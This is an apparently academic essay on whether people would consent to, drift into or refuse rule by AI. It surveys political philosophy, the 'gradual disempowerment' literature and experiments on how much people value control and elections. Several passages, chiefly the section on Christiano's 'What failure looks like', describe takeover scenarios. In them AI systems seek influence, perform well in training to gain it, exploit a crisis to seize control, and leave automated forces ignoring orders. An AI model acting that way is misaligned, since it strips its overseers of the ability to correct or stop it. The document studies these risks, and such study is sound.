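In a passage from 1997 that Luck quotes, Pettit wrote that perhaps only "god-like creatures, machine-like creatures, or whatever" could sustain his ideal state. In 2022 the philosophers Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram argued that government by algorithm might reduce domination. In Hamilton's summary, they gave three reasons: an algorithm has no will, so it can't be a master; it removes the discretion that lets an official treat people as he likes; and it has no moods, hunger or pride to distort its judgement. An applicant for a disability benefit who now has to be polite to a bad-tempered clerk might well feel freer if a program decided her case by published rules.

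Hamilton argues that algorithms already dominate people, but he considers the two positions compatible. He is concerned with advertising and social media, where algorithms influence what people do and think, and people cannot hold the companies to account. In one example, a man shopping for an engagement ring uses a private browser so that ring advertisements on other screens don't spoil the surprise. Nobody has interfered with him, but he has changed his behaviour because of what the system could do. Sparks and Jayaram accept that an algorithm can pass on the will of its makers. They say citizens must keep equal influence over a bank that uses one to decide on loans, so that customers can challenge its decisions.

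Their defence works best for fairly simple machines. A program that applies fixed rules may have no will, but it also can't notice when the rules start to hurt people. The wise and caring ruler that Wozniak hoped for would have to notice this, form a view of what people need and act on it. Such a machine would look much more like an agent with power over people, and it would be hard to maintain that it can't be a master.

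Rost examines a machine of this second kind, a superintelligence with binding authority over a limited field. He tests it on six conditions we normally expect unelected institutions to meet: legitimacy, accountability, the ability to correct them or shut them down, non-domination, limited scope and resilience under stress. He finds structural failures on four. Better institutions might solve two of these, the limits on scope and the lack of resilience. He thinks the other two need new political theory, because people can't assess public justifications they can't understand, and they can't effectively contest a ruler that will always be far more capable than they are.

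He also finds that the safeguards would start to fail together. If a central bank makes a bad decision, a court, a parliamentary committee or a newspaper can call on economists who understand it, and one of these institutions may catch what the others miss. With a superintelligence, none of them might be able to find anyone who could follow its reasoning, so three safeguards would be little better than one.

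Rost's standard requires a proposal to meet all six conditions, though he concedes that existing institutions don't meet all of them perfectly. A defender of machine rule could fairly ask why a machine should have to be better than any government in history. The best answer is that people can usually correct a bad government later, as long as they understand roughly what it is doing.

Machines could perhaps check one another. A commenter on the blog thezvi complains that this is the only restraint on the Minds in Banks's Culture, where humans have no way to hold them to account. Several machines watching one another might well catch more mistakes than one machine would. But people would still depend on the group's goodwill. A peasant might likewise live more safely under a king whose barons restrained him, but would still have no say.

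A superintelligence would at least weaken one old objection to rule by experts. The political scientist Robert Dahl argued that no group of people has the knowledge and virtue to act as guardians over everyone else, but a machine might have both. Rost also cites what Estlund calls the "expert/boss fallacy", the mistake of thinking that knowing better gives someone the right to give orders. For example, a doctor may know what her patient should eat, but she has no right to force him to eat it.

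### Agreeing to something permanent

But the patient could ask her to lock it, and if everyone asked a machine to govern them, Estlund's objection might seem to disappear. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill considered an extreme version of such a request, whether a man may sell himself into slavery. Mill wanted society to leave people alone in matters that concern only themselves, but he would not let a man sell himself, because the principle of freedom "cannot require that he should be free not to be free". Mill argued that we respect a person's choices for the sake of his liberty, and a man who sells himself gives up all future use of that liberty.

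In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick held that a free system would allow people to sell themselves into slavery. For someone who believes that people own themselves as they own their houses, a ban on selling themselves restricts their freedom.

Mill's argument is mainly about whether others should enforce the bargain. It implies that if people voted unanimously for permanent machine rule and later changed their minds, the vote would give the machines no right to hold them to it. But kind machine rule would differ from slavery in ways that matter to Mill. He accepted that life continually requires people to limit their freedom, and people under a kind machine might have more choice in their daily lives than they do now. They would still lose their say over the arrangement itself, and his objection applies fully to that loss but much less to the rest of the arrangement.

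People can also protect their freedom by restricting themselves. Hamilton repeats Pettit's example of an alcoholic who is grateful to a friend for locking up the drink, since this protects his ability to choose sobriety. A country that let a machine control its nuclear weapons so that no angry president could fire them might be doing something similar. The comparison fails if the country never regains control of the weapons and the machine gradually takes over other areas.

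A permanent arrangement would also apply to people who weren't alive to agree to it. Locke held that a father can't bind his children by his own agreement. Thomas Jefferson went further in a 1789 letter to James Madison, arguing that the earth belongs to the living and that every law should expire after 19 years. Madison replied that when one generation takes on obligations mainly to benefit the next, its successors owe something in return. By his reasoning, people born into a healthy and prosperous society under machine rule might have some duty to keep up the arrangement that produced it.

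Every generation binds the next to some extent. People born in a city can't choose where their ancestors built it, and a generation that refused machine rule might leave its children poorer and sicker than they needed to be. But those children could still accept machine rule later, whereas a permanent handover would leave children born after it no way to refuse. This is a strong reason to wait, but it isn't decisive, because waiting does nothing for people who die in the meantime.

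### Contentment under machine rule

A defender of machine rule might say that none of this matters if later generations are happy with it, but their circumstances may have taught them to be happy. Philosophers call desires shaped by circumstances in this way adaptive preferences. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster distinguished the fox, who doesn't realize that he changed his mind because the grapes were out of reach, from the Stoics, who deliberately trained themselves to want less.

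The economist Amartya Sen discussed a survey from 1944, the year after the great Bengal famine, in which people near Calcutta reported on their health. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only about one widow in forty did. Sen had no reason to think the widows were so much healthier. They had probably learned to expect very little, so their lack of complaint was poor evidence of good health.

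However, Sen's example doesn't support ignoring contentment altogether. Doctors could have examined the widows, and they could also examine people living under machine rule. If those people were well fed, lived to 120 and rarely suffered from anxiety, they would be better off in those respects, whatever the machines had taught them to want. Contentment is much weaker evidence about the value of self-government. If people who have never had a say in how their society works don't miss it, the reason may be that it isn't worth having or that they don't know what it is like.

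The same suspicion applies to people who prefer freedom. Citizens of democracies learn from childhood to admire self-government, which may be why Wozniak's remark sounds demeaning to many of them. All desires have a history, so we can't dismiss a desire just for having one. It is more useful to ask, as with Marcuse's false needs, whether people still endorse a want once they know where it came from, provided they also have a real alternative. A machine government could test this honestly by letting some communities govern themselves and allowing anyone to move in either direction. If it shaped people's desires and also closed off the alternatives, their satisfaction would be very weak evidence that its rule was worth accepting.

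### A lease instead of a sale

People might be able to get most of the benefits without a permanent handover. Mill quoted with approval Wilhelm von Humboldt's view that agreements about personal relations or services should never bind anyone beyond a limited time. A country could similarly appoint a machine government for ten years and require a vote to renew it. Rost finds the closest support for this in fiduciary theory, which treats a government much like the trustee of a child's inheritance. A trustee doesn't need the child's consent, but she must act in the child's interests, and someone must be able to remove her.

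Leasing power to a machine for a fixed term would answer Mill's objection and let each generation decide again. It might also satisfy Sparrow, as long as the machine really would leave when its term ended. Some defenders of machine rule would find a lease too weak, because people could dismiss a wise ruler out of vanity or boredom. Luck's decadent humans would have dismissed theirs before attacking the aliens. But Raz's argument and the argument about malaria don't require permanent rule, because they support keeping a machine in power for as long as it governs well.

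The vote would give people a real choice only if they could still manage without the machine. In the *Life* article, Minsky tells Darrach that switching off a system that runs a country's economy would be like cutting off the country's food supply. If people depended on the machine that much when the ten years were up, they would probably renew the lease whatever they thought of the machine.

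## The view that control is lost without anyone agreeing to lose it

Several recent writers expect people to lose control to machines through many sensible decisions about other things, such as how to cut costs or keep up with a rival. They think nobody will ever ask people whether they agree to the result, so it hardly matters whether they would. A vote on renewing a machine government would at least ask them, even if they had only one realistic answer.

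### Kaczynski's passage on drift

Theodore Kaczynski, the American mathematician known as the Unabomber, killed three people and wounded many others with bombs over 17 years. His manifesto against industrial society appeared in 1995. In his *Wired* essay *Why the future doesn't need us*, the computer scientist Bill Joy (2000) quoted a passage from the manifesto that had troubled him. He had read it in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, which doesn't name Kaczynski until the next page. One of the bombs had gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, but admitted that he saw some merit in this one passage.

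Kaczynski supposes that machines can do everything better than people, and considers what happens if they make all their own decisions. He suggests that the human race "might easily permit itself to drift" into depending on them, without people handing over power on purpose or the machines seizing it. People would let machines make more and more decisions because the machines made better ones. Eventually the decisions that keep society running would be too complex for people to make, and they would depend on the machines so much that "turning them off would amount to suicide". Butler's professor had said much the same about steam power, but engineers in his day understood their engines.

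Kaczynski also argues that most people could lose control of their own lives even if humans kept full control of the machines. He thinks a tiny elite would run the large systems and would no longer need anyone else's work. A ruthless elite might kill everyone else, while a kind one might give them enough to eat, a wholesome hobby and "treatment" if they were dissatisfied. He says these people might be happy but would not be free.

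Kaczynski doesn't explain why people would keep letting machines decide once they noticed that they were losing the ability to decide for themselves. If they did so only because the results were better, they could settle for slightly worse results. When Joy asked the computer designer Danny Hillis about Kurzweil's idea that people would merge with robots, Hillis said that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. The Erewhonians had given the same answer. Later writers have described pressures that could work even on people who never got used to the change.

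### Goals that are easy to measure

*What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, starts from the difference between what people want and what they can measure. Police can count reported crimes, but they can't easily count the crimes they have prevented. Because machine-learning systems can try an enormous number of strategies and keep the ones that score best, Christiano expects them to get better at pursuing measurable goals much faster than at pursuing what people really want. A system that had to reduce reported crime might eventually do it by suppressing complaints.

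The imaginary town could have this problem too. Suppose the council judges its budget software by an annual survey of residents. The software might learn that resurfacing roads raises the score but replacing water pipes doesn't, because nobody sees the pipes. Scores would stay high until the pipes burst. A sensible council would then add the pipes to its measure of success. Christiano thinks such repairs will work for a while, but that the system will become too complex for people to correct by their own reasoning. He expects that people will then need machines to design the corrections, and that those machines will pursue measurable goals too.

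*What failure looks like* describes a scenario that Christiano calls "going out with a whimper". People get richer for a time, and well-informed people disagree about whether anything has gone wrong. Investors own shares in ever more profitable companies, but their advisers falsely convince them that they are influencing the world. States that slow down fall behind economically and militarily.

He also describes a more violent ending. Some AI systems might start to seek influence, and they would do well in training because good performance is a way to gain influence. They would make themselves useful until a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster left people unable to recover if many automated systems failed together. Control could also disappear without a disaster, and military leaders might discover the loss when their automated forces ignored an order.

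In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano said people would eventually be unable to reverse such changes because they would have no other options, the system could stop them, and almost none of the "people" doing anything in the world would want the changes reversed. By "people" he seems to have meant mostly AI systems.

These scenarios sound more peaceful than they are. Carl Shulman, commenting on Christiano's post, objected that readers might think they involved no robot armies. He argued that if people tried to take control back, the outcome would depend on who commanded the military, and by then any effective army would be robotic. Christiano also says explicitly that the scenarios assume people fail to build AI that tries to do what its operators want. Someone who expects engineers to solve that problem has much less reason to worry about the gradual loss of control he describes.

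### Why institutions have served people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, published in January 2025, Jan Kulveit and five co-authors argue that people could lose control of their civilisation even if every AI system followed its instructions.

Kulveit and colleagues begin with the fact that economies, cultures and states mostly give people at least some of what they want. People bring this about partly on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But these institutions also need human labour and thought, and Kulveit and colleagues consider this dependence more important. They think it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. A factory owner who needs healthy workers has a reason to keep the town's water clean even if he doesn't care about the people who drink it. If robots do the work, he loses that reason, and only his conscience or the law can make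 him keep the water clean.

*Gradual Disempowerment* then argues that AI could replace people in nearly every role at once. This would weaken both the influence people exert deliberately and the influence they have because they are needed. Where institutions already reward behaviour that harms people, machines might pursue those rewards more effectively. Losses in one area would spread to others until people were "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

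### The economy

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the United States' gross domestic product, and for over a century about 60% of GDP has gone to pay for labour. Kulveit and colleagues use these figures to describe an economy in which people mostly make things for other people. A customer can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas want to earn a living, and she can pay for it because other people value her work.

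Earlier machines took over tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved into work that the machines couldn't do. If AI can do that work too, income will stop flowing mainly to workers, and strikes will lose their force because employers can replace strikers with AI. Companies will also let AI choose suppliers, investments and staff. On this view, people will therefore lose influence as producers, customers and managers.

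They give four reasons why companies would go along with this. A firm whose managers check every decision may lose to a faster rival. Firms can copy an AI system but not an experienced employee. Employers face minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes when they hire people, but few comparable costs when they use AI. Firms and students will stop investing in skills they expect machines to take over, which makes people less useful before the machines are ready.

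The last of these could make a forecast partly self-fulfilling. If young people avoid accountancy because they expect AI to do the accounts, companies may have to use AI because they can't find accountants. The imaginary town lost its budget officers in a similar way, as they retired one by one.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that workers will compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with AI acting by itself. Many workers would then lose their jobs to other people, who would have a strong interest in letting the change continue.

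### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" to cover beliefs and customs as well as art and media. They say ideas compete to spread, some by helping the people who hold them and others by exploiting those people's weaknesses. Until now, even a harmful idea has needed living people to pass it on. The Shakers, for example, an American sect that forbade its members to have children, have almost died out. If AI systems can create ideas, choose among them and pass them on, an idea could spread even if it left too few healthy people to believe it.

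An early example in the paper is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. This shows that a pattern can spread partly because machines reproduce it easily. But people also spread it because they found it fascinating, so the example doesn't show that culture can do without them. According to the paper, the actual harm was small.

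People have good reasons to welcome machines into their culture. Few people have friends with unlimited patience and affection, but a company can build a chatbot that supplies both. Companies can also offer everyone a private tutor or songs made to their taste. As more people talk, learn and entertain themselves through AI, those who avoid it lose touch with the rest, as people who left Facebook did in Loeb's example.

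Human culture might even flourish in such a world. Kulveit and colleagues compare human culture there to many Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than before, although the cultures are marginal in the states where their people live. Similarly, people might write more and better songs than ever while having less say over what their society values.

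### The state

Governments have needed people to pay taxes, fight wars and staff offices. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that this need helped make states more responsive, and Kulveit and colleagues add that the demand for educated workers and willing soldiers encouraged governments to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator depends on police officers who could refuse to shoot.

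AI could remove each of these constraints. If most tax revenue came from AI companies, a government would lose less by neglecting its citizens' education or freedom. Automated police and soldiers wouldn't refuse orders out of sympathy with a crowd, and surveillance systems might predict a protest before it began. If AI also drafted and interpreted laws, people could become unable to follow them without its help. Elections might continue, but politicians would depend on AI for advice on which laws to pass and how to write them.

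Governments would have reasons to accept all this even if they had no wish to oppress anyone. Automated administration could be cheaper, more consistent and less prone to petty corruption. A country that kept people in charge of its defences might also fall behind a rival that didn't.

The authors cite as evidence rentier states, which live on oil or other outside income and often answer less to their citizens. The comparison only partly supports their argument. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so income that doesn't depend on taxpayers needn't destroy institutions that already work. But Norway still needs its citizens as soldiers, officials and police. No existing country can do without people in all these roles, so the theory's most important prediction is difficult to test before it comes true.

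### How one loss leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on a healthy institution to protect people from a failing one would move the problem to the healthy one. If workers lose their wages, for instance, the government could tax AI companies and share out the money. But citizens who used to support the state through their taxes would then depend on it for their income, which would give the state power over them while their own influence was shrinking. A government that regulated AI in the media to protect culture would likewise gain more influence over what voters believed.

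The links between institutions don't inherently favour human interests. Tobacco companies used their money for decades to influence public attitudes and government policy. As AI companies grow richer, they will have similar reasons to seek laws and attitudes that help them replace people, which would make them richer still. On this view, AI systems might also be better than people at finding opportunities for such influence.

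"Gradual Disempowerment" proposes measuring how much influence people are losing, for example by tracking AI's share of GDP and how many large corporate decisions AI makes. It also proposes limiting AI's influence through taxes and compulsory human oversight, and strengthening people's influence through faster and more representative democratic procedures. It calls for research on how to keep a whole society of people and machines serving human interests, since aligning each AI system separately wouldn't be enough. But it acknowledges that "no one has a concrete plausible plan", and expects limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps. The more a limit costs, the greater the reward for evading it, and if only some countries adopt it, the most powerful economies may end up in the countries whose people have the least influence.

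### From dependence to permanent loss

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published two months after the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe how such a process could become hard to reverse. In their scenario, AI first writes emails, then runs projects and departments, and finally manages supply chains too large for any person to oversee. Companies need more AI to keep up with the pace AI sets, and people lose the skills to take over from it. They compare the result to a power grid, which a country could not shut down without immense harm. They say control would pass to AI without a coup, through "small, apparently sensible decisions" to save time or money.

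They add that a government would endanger its country by removing AI from its armed forces. In the same work, they advise states to adopt AI weapons and to carefully bring AI into military command. Their advice illustrates the pressure they describe. People who understand where the process could lead may still recommend the next step because they are more afraid of what a rival will do.

People depend completely on the power grid, yet they can still elect a government that regulates the electricity companies, changes their prices or replaces coal with wind, so the grid is a less worrying comparison than it first appears. Sienicki and Sienicki, in their October 2026 analysis, make the general point by breaking gradual disempowerment into three steps, each of which needs its own evidence: people transfer important decisions to AI, then lose meaningful influence, then lose every realistic means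 of getting it back.

They also distinguish how little influence people have now from how likely they are to lose it for good. People in a country under a brief military occupation have very little influence but may soon recover it. People in a rich democracy could still have a lot of influence while losing the institutions that would let them change course later.

Their formula shows why gradual loss needs separate attention. Let E be the event that humanity dies out, permanently loses the capacity for civilisation or permanently loses its influence, and let C be a civilisation-wide catastrophe that AI helps to cause. Then

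P(E) = P(E and C) + P(E and not C).

Many discussions of AI risk concern the first term. Permanent disempowerment without a catastrophe belongs to the second, and leaving it out means assuming that its probability is zero. Sienicki and Sienicki give no figure for it, but Kulveit and colleagues quote Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who in 2024 estimated an additional 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to advanced AI and die out as a result. That is one person's judgement, and checking it would require a separate estimate for each step.

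By this standard, Kulveit and colleagues argue plausibly that people might be unable to recover control because they would have lost the votes, strikes, skills and soldiers they would need. They haven't shown that people would lose all of these, or that they would lose them all before reacting.

### Were people ever in control?

The economist Tyler Cowen called the paper one of the smarter arguments he had seen, but said he was very far from convinced. He asked when humans had ever been in control. Asimov's Susan Calvin had made the same point about the world economy.

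The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied to Cowen in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. He agreed that nobody had ever steered humanity as a whole. But he argued that people's preferences, though unequally weighted, had still shaped events because those in power needed people's cooperation. When a system failed them badly enough, people could eventually change or replace it. On this view, people can lose important influence even though no person or government ever had full control.

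Cowen also expected AI systems to check one another. He pointed out that societies rarely unite against an individual, even though she would have almost no bargaining power if they did. He thought AI systems in China and America were unlikely to collude, and that "checks and balances forever" was more likely. His argument would be a good reply to fears of a machine conspiracy, but Mowshowitz notes that the paper doesn't predict one. He argues that rivalry between human nations has never protected monkeys, and competition among machines could itself push people aside.

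The comparison with monkeys assumes that people would have nothing left to bargain with. Cowen might answer that people would own the machines, whereas monkeys never owned us. Mowshowitz thinks many owners would set their AI systems free to act on their own because this would be more efficient. He offers little evidence for this, but owners may lose control even if they don't free their systems. A shareholder who can't understand or influence a company's decisions receives its profits without much control over it, as Christiano's investors do.

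### Machines that stay loyal

Mowshowitz expects people to lose control even if everyone has a superintelligent AI that obeys only them. These AIs could warn people about what was happening and help them resist, but resisting might still leave them worse off. Suppose the owner of a small airline asks her AI whether her managers should keep the right to overrule its decisions. It might warn her that people are gradually losing control of the industry, but it might also have to tell her that her airline will go bankrupt if her managers keep that right and her rivals' managers don't.

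The advisers could do more if they worked together. A million people can't easily negotiate an agreement to keep humans in charge, but their advisers might do it in an afternoon and then watch for cheating. Kulveit and colleagues propose AI delegates and tools for collective bargaining, among other things. Mowshowitz also thinks asking a well-aligned AI how to prevent gradual disempowerment "could work", but he wouldn't want to rely on it because people might take irreversible steps before they asked. So the objection identifies a real way to keep control, provided people use it early enough and accept limits that apply to everyone.

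Using an AI adviser might create a new dependence. According to *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), an adviser that can only talk gains real power as its user stops questioning its answers. A woman who always votes as her adviser suggests still has her vote, but the adviser decides how she uses it. If the adviser is loyal, she may get better government. She has ceded control only if she can no longer disagree with it or do without it.

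Chin and colleagues argue that humanity might instead keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. For example, a parliament might never understand the software that runs its hospitals but still decide who receives treatment and change the rules when patients complain. Kulveit and colleagues would question why the hospitals would keep responding to patients once neither the hospitals nor the parliament needed them.

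### Could voters stop it?

Voters can act before they lose their power. Governments still need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and Kulveit and colleagues believe it is currently possible to intervene. A majority that wanted to keep people in important jobs could require it by law.

The change might also be hard to miss. According to Mowshowitz, the writer Benjamin Todd thinks "gradual" disempowerment could take only five to ten years, and Mowshowitz thinks the point of no return could come sooner. Butler's Erewhonians had expected a change too slow to shock anyone. If machines replaced most workers within a decade, many people would be shocked, and they would have two or three elections in which to respond. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which criticises gradual scenarios, notes that they assume, openly or not, that AI will keep progressing without interruption while people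 lose power, but angry voters could interrupt that progress.

Mowshowitz doubts that they would succeed. If countries can't agree to pause AI development, he argues, they will find it even harder to limit its use, because every firm and government would have to give up some advantage. He also asks what human oversight would achieve if the overseers couldn't follow the decisions and knew they would lose their jobs for slowing things down. A law could require a human signature on every loan without giving the person who signs any real say.

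Voters could reply that countries already enforce costly rules against powerful firms, such as bans on child labour and limits on working hours. But countries could adopt those rules one at a time and remain fairly rich, whereas a country that limited AI while its rivals used it for weapons and research might lose much more. Whether voters can keep control therefore depends on how large an advantage countries gain by removing people, and on whether rivals can check that others are keeping their promises to limit AI.

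Pensioners are evidence against the claim that states neglect people they don't need. In many democracies they do little paid work but receive large transfers from the state and have considerable political influence. Mowshowitz also doubts that the link between taxation and representation is crucial, and puts more weight on people's ability to rebel or refuse to work. Pensioners can't do much of either, but they have votes, savings and working children who expect to be old one day. If nobody worked, they would no longer have working children to protect them, and no society has yet tested whether votes and savings alone would be enough.

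### Choices that nobody made together

People who can't coordinate can lose control without agreeing to it, even though someone has to buy the software and dismiss the staff. They can choose every step without choosing the outcome. Suppose two delivery companies each make £10 million a year with human managers. If one hands its decisions to AI and the other doesn't, the first makes £14 million and the second £3 million. If both do it, each makes £8 million, because competition forces them to pass the savings on to customers.

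Each company makes more by switching to AI, whether the other keeps its managers (£14 million instead of £10 million) or switches too (£8 million instead of £3 million). So both switch, and each makes £8 million instead of the £10 million it would have made if neither had. Each board decided only to replace its own managers, and might have voted against removing managers from the whole industry.

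The customers got cheaper deliveries and may be perfectly happy, but they didn't agree to an industry without managers either.

The objection is stronger against people who could set rules for everyone. If ministers understood the problem and had the power to limit what companies handed over to machines, but chose not to use it, they would have done something close to giving up control on purpose. Competition is a much better excuse for a small firm than for a large government, though governments also compete with one another.

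What people know also matters, because anyone who has read Kulveit and colleagues has at least heard where the separate steps might lead. If she carries on because she sees no way to stop the process alone, she is acquiescing rather than drifting, though she still hasn't consented.

### Butler's account and the modern one

| | Butler, 1863 to 1872 | *Gradual Disempowerment* |
|---|---|---|
| What drives the transfer? | Better food and clothing for less money, custom, and competition between people who own machines | Competition between firms and between states, and machines that do most things better or more cheaply |
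| Do people notice? | Each change is too small to shock them | They may notice but be unable to coordinate, and prosperity may hide the loss |
| Do machines want power? | They needn't, though the professor suspects that they may become conscious | They needn't |
| Do machines need people? | Yes, to feed, repair and reproduce them | Less and less |
| How does it end? | Machines keep people as people keep domestic animals | People lose their influence for good, and perhaps their livelihoods too |
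| What is the remedy? | Destroy the machines, or at least the recent ones | Measure people's influence, limit AI's, and redesign institutions |

The two accounts agree on more than the table suggests. The Erewhonians who favoured machine rule expected the machines to treat people kindly only while people were profitable to them. Kulveit and colleagues apply the same condition to human institutions and ask what will happen when people no longer meet it. Cellarius compared future humans to well-kept horses and dogs, while Kulveit and colleagues, in their worst case for the economy, compare them to cattle on an industrial farm, "fed and housed by systems they neither comprehend nor influence".

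Kulveit and colleagues explain much better than Butler why an attempt to resist might fail. Butler's professor persuades a whole country to destroy its machines, and it succeeds, though the effort brings a civil war. Butler says little about how machines might change a government's reasons for listening to its people, or how people who lose their wages might also lose political power.

But Butler takes seriously the possibility that people might understand the bargain and still want it, as some of his Erewhonians do. Kulveit and colleagues treat a permanent loss of influence as a catastrophe even if living standards don't fall, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards its own ends. They don't try to persuade readers who would happily give that up. Butler also recognises that people might prefer to refuse the bargain even if refusing were painful, while Kulveit and colleagues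 write more about whether refusal would work than about how many people would want it.

Comfort matters less in the modern account, and its role varies by domain. It gives people a reason to use AI companions, tutors and entertainment, much as Butler would have expected. Companies and governments mostly adopt AI for profit or security, and the comfort it brings their customers and citizens is a by-product. If AI stopped making life more pleasant, people might stop using chatbots, but an army that feared its rivals would still keep its automated weapons.

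Comfort can also hide the loss of control. Kulveit and colleagues expect rapid growth and better public services to make people's shrinking influence harder to see, and Christiano lists "appear to be prosperous" among the easily measured goals that machines would pursue. People in that position wouldn't have agreed to trade control for comfort, because nobody would have told them that they were giving anything up.

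## The view that people would refuse, and the experiments that test it

Many people might refuse if someone told them what they were giving up. Butler's Erewhonians refused even though it meant a civil war, and real people also accept losses to run their own affairs. Colonies have demanded independence without working out whether it would make them richer. Young adults leave comfortable family homes for worse food and a shared bathroom, and some employees give up a safe salary to work longer hours for themselves.

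People could refuse machine rule even if they didn't value control above everything else. They would only need to value it for its own sake and be comfortable enough that more comfort mattered little to them. A hungry woman may trade her vote for food. Once she is well fed, well housed and healthy, each further improvement does less for her, but she may want a say in how she lives as much as ever. On this view, if machines made everyone rich, people would be less willing to give up control for more comfort.

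These examples don't prove that people value control for itself. The colony may have expected better government, and the employee may have overrated her business idea. To test the claim, experimenters have to account for the results people expect and see whether people still give something up to stay in control.

### What people pay to rely on themselves

In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012) ran an experiment with 108 people, most of them students, at the University of Delaware. Each participant and a partner took different quizzes of ten logic questions. Before the quiz, 86 of the participants looked at every question in both quizzes for 15 seconds and estimated the chance that the person assigned it would answer correctly. They then made ten choices between two bets. One bet paid $20 if the participant correctly answered a particular question from her own quiz, and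 the other paid $20 if her partner correctly answered a particular question from his. The screen showed her estimates for both questions, so someone who cared only about money would always have bet on the question with the higher estimate.

Suppose a woman gives herself a 50% chance and her partner a 55% chance. Betting on herself is worth 0.50 × $20 = $10 on average, and betting on him is worth 0.55 × $20 = $11. If she bets on herself anyway, she gives up $1 of expected winnings to keep control of the outcome. In another choice, his chance is nine points better than hers, and she bets on him. She therefore stops paying for control when his advantage is somewhere between five and nine points. The experimenters took the midpoint, seven points, so her control premium is 0.07 × $20 = $1.40.

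The average premium calculated this way was $1.19. It fell to $0.62 when the experimenters assumed that people who had always followed their own estimates had no premium. The chosen bets paid about $8 on average, so people gave up between 8% and 15% of what they could expect to win.

Because the method uses people's own estimates, overconfidence can't explain the premium. Participants did overrate themselves, but the experimenters counted that separately. Telling some participants more about the partner and his questions did not lower the average person's premium, which suggests that it didn't come from reluctance to bet on someone they knew little about.

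Owens, Grossman and Fackler published the study in a journal in 2014 under the same title. They reported that participants bet on themselves 64.9% of the time, although their own estimates justified doing so only 56.4% of the time. The 2012 draft gave a smaller gap, 59.9% against 56.3%, but the same premium of 8% to 15%.

Only a minority of participants paid a premium for control. By the stricter method, 45 of the 69 participants whose choices followed a consistent rule had no premium, 18 had a positive one, and six gave up money to avoid relying on themselves. Almost everyone chose the better bet when the two chances differed by more than 20 percentage points. Even those who wanted control generally gave it up when keeping it cost too much, which is roughly what the Erewhonians who favoured machine rule would have predicted.

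But the partner in this experiment never made a decision for anyone. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014), by the economists Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz, came closer to testing whether people value authority. Participants could make a decision about a project themselves or delegate it to an agent, whose effort could vary. Each participant named the lowest effort at which she would let the agent decide, the point at which she was indifferent between deciding and delegating. At that point, each option amounted to a lottery with known odds and payoffs. The experimenters later showed her the two lotteries without saying where they came from, and asked how much each was worth to her.

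Someone who cared only about payoffs would have valued the two lotteries equally. Most participants placed a higher value on the lottery that came from delegating, by about 17% on average. They had therefore demanded extra compensation for letting someone else decide.

These experiments used real money, but not much of it. If the premium stayed at 8% to 15% for larger decisions, a woman who earned £30,000 a year would give up between £2,400 and £4,500 a year to keep control, and machines that doubled her income could more than compensate her for losing it. But there is little reason to assume the premium would stay the same. She might happily let a stranger answer a quiz question for her, yet refuse any sum to let him choose her job.

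### What people would charge for their vote

Surveys can cover larger stakes, although respondents only have to imagine them. Adserà, Arenas and Boix (2023), in *Estimating the value of democracy relative to other institutional and economic outcomes*, surveyed 2,000 people in each of Brazil, France and the United States. In their conjoint experiment, each respondent saw seven pairs of imaginary societies and chose one from each pair. The societies' features varied at random so that the researchers could work out how much each feature mattered. These features were whether people chose the national government through free elections, the respondent's own income, the average income, inequality, public health insurance, and whether effort or connections helped people get ahead.

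Free elections raised the chance that someone would choose a society by about 40 percentage points in Brazil and France and by more than 50 in the United States. The researchers estimated how much income elections were worth to people by dividing the effect of elections by the effect of income. If elections added two points to a society's rating and extra income equal to the national average added one, elections would be worth two average incomes. By this method, people would have given up free elections only for a raise of 168% of the average income in Brazil, 219% in the United States and 236% in France.

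No respondent was offered a raise that large. The incomes on offer ranged only from 0.8 to 1.25 times the national average, and the researchers extrapolated from that range. Their estimate would be too low if extra money matters less to people who already have a lot.

It does seem to matter less. In 2025 the same researchers ran a similar survey in eight countries, with incomes of up to about 2.8 times the average. *The Value of Income, Safety and Elections across the World* (Adsera, Arenas and Boix, 2026) found that each further increase in income did less to attract people, while the appeal of free elections stayed about the same. As incomes rose, it therefore took more money to make up for losing elections. This supports the argument that abundance would make people harder to bribe, at least over the range of incomes in the survey. It also suggests that poor people would give up elections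 for less money. In the 2023 study, Brazilians would have given them up for about $2,100 a month and Americans for about $13,200, after adjusting for the cost of living.

However, people in some countries cared much less about elections. The average respondent in urban China would have given them up for about a quarter of the country's average income, while Americans wanted two or three times their country's average, depending on which of the paper's figures is used. Elections made respondents more likely to choose a society by at most 10 percentage points in China and India, but by more than 25 in Argentina, Mexico and the United States. People in all eight countries valued income and safety highly, and in Singapore safety mattered most.

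The evidence on India is mixed. *Are People Willing to Trade Away Democracy for Desirable Outcomes?*, another conjoint experiment, found that people in Egypt, India, Italy, Japan, Thailand and the United States consistently prioritized living in a safe country with free elections. Respondents in an authoritarian country may also be careful about what they tell a survey company. But the differences between countries are too large to say that people in general would refuse. Adsera and colleagues note that more people chose freedom than security as their main concern in only five of over sixty countries in the World Values Survey.

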